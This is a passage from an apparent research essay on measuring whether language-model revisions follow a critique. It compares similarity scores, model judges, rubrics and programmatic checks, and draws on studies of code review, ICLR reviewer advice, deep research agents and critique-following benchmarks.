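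No published study appears to have trained a model with similarity to a critique as its reward, so the argument here rests on how the scores work and on related experiments. A direct test would start with one model that revises a draft after reading a critique, and train several copies of it with the same method and number of steps but different rewards. One copy would be rewarded for its revision's similarity to the critique. The others would be rewarded for similarity to a critique of a different draft of the same text, for similarity to a good human revision, for length, or at random. At several points during training, people who did not know which reward each copy received would judge whether its new revisions made the requested change and how good they were, with separate results for additions, removals and corrections.

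Similarity to the critique would pass the test if training on it raised incorporation clearly above the levels reached with the mismatched critiques, length and random rewards. The increase would have to hold for removals as well as additions, and continue as the score rose. Similarity would fail if the score rose while incorporation stayed flat or the revisions quoted more and more of the critique. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in incorporation from 50% to 60%, the researchers would need about 390 judged revisions from each of the two models they compare, and as many again for each type of critique they want to test separately.

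## Asking directly whether the critique was addressed

ROUGE and BLEU scores were misleading in the asthma example, but a careful reader given the critique "Remove the claim that the drug cures asthma" would simply check whether the claim is still in the revision. A language model can do the same, and for some requests an ordinary program can too. Both methods check directly whether the critique was addressed, so they avoid the errors that come from measuring shared words instead.

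### Judges, rubrics and checks

InstructRM, from the 2023 comparison, is a model judge that reads the draft, the critique and the revision. Such a judge needs the draft to distinguish changes from text that was already there.

A *rubric* splits the critique into one question per requested change. The critique about the boyfriend gives five: whether "committed" is gone, and whether the summary includes the visit at four months, the denial, the earlier lies and the woman's dilemma. The revision that the similarity filter chose would score three out of five, or slightly more with partial credit for placing the visit "early on". *RefineBench* (2025) uses checklists like this to grade revisions on 1,000 problems. Most models improved a lot when revising with feedback, but little without it.

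A *deterministic check* is a program that tests for the requested change by a fixed rule. It can count words, search for a phrase or run a piece of code. It takes little compute and always gives the same answer, but it tests only what its author wrote into it. A check that the phrase "cures asthma" is gone would wrongly pass "the drug is a cure for asthma" and wrongly reject "no trial shows that the drug cures asthma". It would also pass an empty page, so checks for removals need a second check on what should remain, such as the statement about side effects.

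### How often judges agree with people

Code review is a good place to test judges, because the platform stores every comment and every later change. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied 5,652 comments on GitHub, about a fifth of them by people and the rest by AI tools. Their judge works in two stages:

1. GPT-4.1 decides whether the comment contains a specific request, and lists the requests it finds. This removes praise and vague advice such as "Suggest to test thoroughly".
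2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the list with the later changes to the file, and decides whether the developer addressed all of the requests, some or none.

The researchers tested the judge on 150 labelled comments, all on files that had later changed. It was 91.5% accurate at telling comments with at least one addressed request from the rest. Always giving the most common answer for each source of comments would have been 73% accurate, so the judge made about two thirds fewer errors. Its true accuracy is probably a little lower, because the researchers picked the best pair of models on the same 150 comments. Two annotators working independently also disagreed about some of the labels, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.76 on the full set of six labels.

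When applied to all the comments, the judge labelled 60% of those by people as addressed, but only 1% to 19% of those by the four AI tools. Platforms also record when somebody closes a comment thread, which is easier to collect but a poor substitute for checking whether the comment was addressed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at one company, Beko, where 73.8% of automated comments were marked "resolved". The paper points out that closing a thread, applying a suggested edit and repairing the fault are different events.

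The largest count of this kind comes from *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, in which an AI system sent advice to reviewers at the ICLR 2025 conference. Of the 18,946 reviewers who received advice, 5,031 changed their reviews. Claude Sonnet 3.5 compared the two versions of each changed review and classified 12,222 of the 18,322 pieces of advice as followed.

To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 222 pieces of advice by hand, and the judge agreed with 92% of the labels. It accepted 13 items that the labeller had rejected and rejected two that the labeller had accepted. After rechecking these 15, the researchers decided that the labeller had been wrong about ten, which left five possible errors. But they describe rechecking only the disagreements, which favours the judge, because the judge and the labeller might have made the same mistake on some of the other items. The 92%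 is therefore a safer estimate of the judge's accuracy than one based on the five remaining errors.

The judge's instructions also required it to answer no whenever the reviewer's original comment still appeared word for word. Read literally, this rule rejects any revision that keeps a comment and adds to it. Yet in one of the paper's own examples of successful advice, the reviewer kept a complaint about the reviewed paper's narrow focus and added two questions copied from the advice.

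Similarity to the advice would have caught that example easily but failed on another. A reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" In the advice, the reviewer was told that the paper seemed to report results for one Llama model, and was asked what else they wanted to know. The new comment was "How is the performance on Llama3 with the alpaca dataset?" This addresses the advice, but its ROUGE-1 F1 with the advice is 0.16, slightly below the original comment's 0.18.

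A judge's count still does not show how many changes the advice caused, since 9.4% of reviewers who received no advice also changed their reviews. The researchers could have estimated the advice's effect by generating advice for these reviewers too, withholding it, and asking the judge how often their changes happened to match it.

Checking each requirement separately also works well for a related task. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) had a model predict what a user would ask for next, and a judge decide whether the prediction met every requirement of the real request. The judge voted three times on each pair of prediction and request, and its majority verdict matched a person's on 93 of 100 pairs (kappa 0.86). Agreement was 95% when the votes were unanimous but 50% on the four pairs with a split vote, which suggests sending split votes to a person.

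### What the revision damaged

A revision can make the requested change and spoil something else. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured both outcomes for five *deep research agents*, systems that search the web and write long reports. Each research question came with a rubric written by experts, which lists what a good report should cover. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each item as absent (0), partly covered (0.5) or fully covered (1). The researchers then picked an item that the report did not fully cover, had a model write a critique asking for it, and scored the revised report on the whole rubric again:

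incorporation rate = requested items fully covered after revision / requested items

break rate = items whose score fell / items at least partly covered before

On average, the agents incorporated 92% of the requested items and broke 31% of what they had already covered. If a report covers 12 of 20 items, the revision adds the one the critique asked for and, if every break loses the whole item, drops nearly four others. Coverage fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of agent and dataset. The break rate was 21% even for critiques that asked only for a change of format, which should leave the content alone.

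A filter that checked only incorporation would accept nearly all of these revisions, including most of the damaged ones. The break rate is far more useful for choosing among them. Measuring it requires a list of what the draft already does well, which a developer without an expert rubric would have to get from a model or a person.

Two of the researchers checked 60 of the judge's scores, for 30 items that it had marked as covered before the revision and worse afterwards. They agreed with at least 95% of the scores, so the declines the judge reported were mostly real, but the check did not measure how many it missed.

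Simple measures reduced the damage. When GPT-4.1 first turned the critique into a step-by-step plan of edits, the break rate of OpenAI's agent fell from 30% to 16%. When a separate model did the revising, the break rate fell to 11%. A program could detect some damage without a judge by counting citations. After a general request to reflect and revise, Perplexity's agent returned reports with no citations 68% of the time.

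Earlier critiques need rechecking too. After three rounds of revision, Perplexity's agent still satisfied only 66% of all the requests it had received, although it had satisfied most of them when they first came.

Neither rate helps if the critique is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examined a system that converts pictures of tables into text and revises its output after comments from a model. When the system followed a comment that contradicted the correct table, accuracy fell in 13 of 20 cases. When it followed a correct comment, accuracy rose in seven of eight. A judge that always detected correctly whether a comment was followed would have accepted all 28 revisions.

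### Planted errors and real complaints

The most serious evidence against judges comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026), which tested them on errors the researchers had planted and on complaints from real users.

For the planted errors, they took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model damage each one in four ways, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. The model also wrote a short complaint that named the fix. For the real complaints, they searched public chatbot conversations and kept 1,000 complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question.

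Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3 8B then revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision addressed the complaint. People checked a sample of its verdicts, with agreement (kappa) of 0.81 on planted errors and 0.24 on real complaints.

In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

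κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The judge accepted about 60% of the revisions made for real complaints. If people accepted a similar share, they would agree with the judge on 52% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 64%. The same calculation for planted errors gives about 93% agreement, compared with 66% by chance.

Some drop is unsurprising, because a planted error is a single fault with a known fix, which the judge could read in the complaint. A real user may write only "that is incorrect", so the judge has to work out what was wrong before it can tell whether the revision fixed it. The researchers therefore treat its verdicts on real complaints as an approximation. The sample also had only 63 cases, and the annotators may have made mistakes. They said they could not guarantee that a revision had introduced no new errors.

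The researchers then asked the same judge which of the two revisions was better. They looked at the cases where the judge had already found that only the revision made with the complaint addressed it. The last column of the table shows how often the judge preferred that revision.

| Complaints | Reviser | Addressed without the complaint | Addressed with the complaint | Cases where only the second did | Judge preferred the second |
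|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3 8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real | Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% | 274 | 54.0% |

In the third row, the judge chose the revision that had not addressed the complaint 62.8% of the time and called the rest ties. A filter based on that question would do worse than chance on cases where the complaint had made the difference.

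These figures depend on the first set of verdicts being right, and for real complaints they often were not. Wrong verdicts are also concentrated in the cases that the researchers selected. If the judge wrongly failed just 3% of the planted-error revisions in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the fault without help, those mistakes would make up about 50 of the 205 cases in the first row, and there would be no reason to prefer the second revision in any of them. The true failure rate is therefore probably lower than the table suggests, particularly for real complaints. It is unlikely to be zero, since Qwen3 8B's planted errors provide many more cases and the judge still got about a fifth of them wrong.

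In the 2023 experiment on summaries, about three fifths of the successful revisions would have succeeded without the critique. The table implies a figure of about nine tenths for Gemini 3 Flash on planted errors. Both estimates assume that a critique never prevents a fix. As models get better at finding faults themselves, a judge's "yes" becomes weaker evidence that the critique caused the change.

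### Why the question matters

"Does this revision address the complaint?" is a question about incorporation, while "Which revision is better?" is about quality. The two prompts in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study also differed in that only the first included the complaint. The second contained the conversation, the two revisions and instructions to consider accuracy, helpfulness, clarity and tone, so the judge had to find the fault itself and weigh it against everything else.

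The judge preferred the original answer 97% to 99% of the time when the alternative differed only by a planted error. But two full revisions differ in many ways, and those written without the complaint had a larger share of style and layout changes. The researchers conclude that the judge was biased towards such changes. They did not report a test in which the judge saw the complaint and then picked the better revision, so it's unclear how much of the problem showing it the complaint would fix.

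Judges also did worse on faults they couldn't fix unaided. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash compare revisions by Qwen3 8B, of which only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without the complaint, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with the complaint. This is a particular problem for a training filter. Critiques are most valuable when they point out something the model would have missed, and a judge with similar abilities is likely to miss it too unless it can read the critique.

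The reverse mistake is also possible, since InstructRM, which asked about incorporation, was worse than a word count at finding the summaries people liked. A developer who wants good texts and a developer who wants a model that follows critiques need different questions, and one who wants both should ask them separately. For the asthma critique, there would be three:

- Does the revision still state or imply that the drug cures asthma?
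- Does it still contain everything else that was correct in the draft?
- Ignoring the critique, which of these revisions is the best text?

Specific questions like the first also remove some of the judge's discretion. "Does the revision address the critique?" lets the judge decide whether a softened claim, such as "the drug may cure asthma", is good enough.

### What checkable tasks show about following critiques

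A filter's usefulness depends on how often revisions fail to follow a critique. This is easier to measure on tasks with a right answer, because the result does not depend on a judge's opinion.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models questions from nine sets, including competition mathematics, science and general knowledge. When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote it a critique, using the correct answer and a worked solution where one existed. A program hid the final answer if the critique revealed it. The model could then try again, up to ten attempts in all.

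Accuracy rose quickly over the first few attempts and then levelled off. Detailed critiques helped much more than being told only that the answer was wrong. With detailed critiques, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, a mathematics competition, 26.7 points higher. But every model stayed below the accuracy it would have reached by making full use of the critiques. On AIME, even the best models ended 15% to 25% short.

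The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify Claude 3.7's remaining failures. Depending on the question set, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude failing to use a sound critique, and others to poor critiques. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of these classifications. The models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not explain the failures, and the cause remains unknown.

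As with the automatic tests for programs, a right answer is only indirect evidence that the model followed the critique. A model may also correct the step that the critique identified and still get the answer wrong because of a new mistake. Requests about the text itself avoid this problem. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues, a separate group, used requirements that a program can fully check, such as an exact word count, a given word in a given position, or a number of sentences without certain words. After each revision, the program listed every remaining violation. Nineteen models had up to eight revisions to satisfy all the requirements at once.

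Average success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The best models of 2026 therefore follow correct, explicit critiques of this kind almost perfectly when given several attempts. Among the smaller models, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The differences did not come from the first drafts, since Llama still beat three other small models by 42 to 77 points when they all started from identical drafts on the word-count task.

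A program can filter revisions with near-perfect accuracy when the request is exact, but developers seldom need that filter for the strongest models. They need one for vague or subjective critiques, for which no program exists and judges agree least with people. Deterministic checks are still useful for smaller models and for the exact parts of a mixed critique.

### Cost, and where similarity still helps

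Judges cost more than embeddings, but they are not expensive compared with the rest of the process. Don-Yehiya and colleagues spent about $2,000 on Gemini for their whole study, which covered at least 18,000 judgements, creating the errors and writing half of the revisions. Each judgement therefore cost at most about 11 cents. At that price, judging five revisions of each of 5,000 drafts, the size of the 2023 training set, would cost at most $2,800. Judging shorter texts or using a smaller judge would cost much less. Chen and colleagues used a small judge to grade reports, while a single report from OpenAI's larger research agent cost an estimated $5 to $8. Unless it reasons at length first, a judge writes only a short verdict, so it will usually cost less than the revision it checks.

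Similarity scores can reduce the number of cases sent to the judge if they compare the right texts. The safest comparison is between the revision and the draft. The ICLR researchers treated a review as unchanged if fewer than five edits separated its two versions, and never sent it to the judge. Sun and colleagues ruled out 65% of their comments because the file had not changed afterwards. They treat these cases as certain, which is slightly too confident, because a developer can answer "add a test for this" in another file. Anyone who wants to keep justified refusals should set unchanged texts aside instead of counting them as failures.

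Comparing a revision with all earlier drafts shows when a model is stuck. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, 79% to 90% of the failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly, depending on the type of requirement. Runs with many repeats in the first four revisions were also much less likely to succeed in the next four. In *Feedback Friction*, the researchers generated 25 new answers at a time and discarded those that matched an earlier wrong one, which raised accuracy, though not to the target.

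A revision can change the text without correcting it. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation from runs that had got stuck repeating a draft, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B produced a different draft on the next attempt rose by 42 percentage points, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%. We can therefore reject a revision by comparing drafts, but should never accept one on that basis alone.

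Similarity can also narrow a long list before a judge reads it. *GoodPoint* (2026) looked for critiques of a scientific paper that made the same point. It first discarded pairs with an embedding similarity below 0.55 if people had written both critiques, or below 0.45 if a model had written one. The researchers set these thresholds from a labelled sample so that they would discard few true matches. GPT-5.2 then judged the remaining pairs, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.91 against human labels. Comparing two critiques is easier than comparing a critique with an edit.

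Using similarity scores to narrow the candidates suits tasks like ARIES, where a judge would otherwise have to read every edit to a long paper. With several revisions of one draft, it could discard revisions that correctly removed text before the judge saw them. A developer can save money in that case by comparing the revisions with each other and judging only one from each group of near-identical texts. The similarity threshold for grouping has to be high, because embedding models often miss a "not" or a changed date. A revision that is very similar to the critique is still worth flagging as possible copying.
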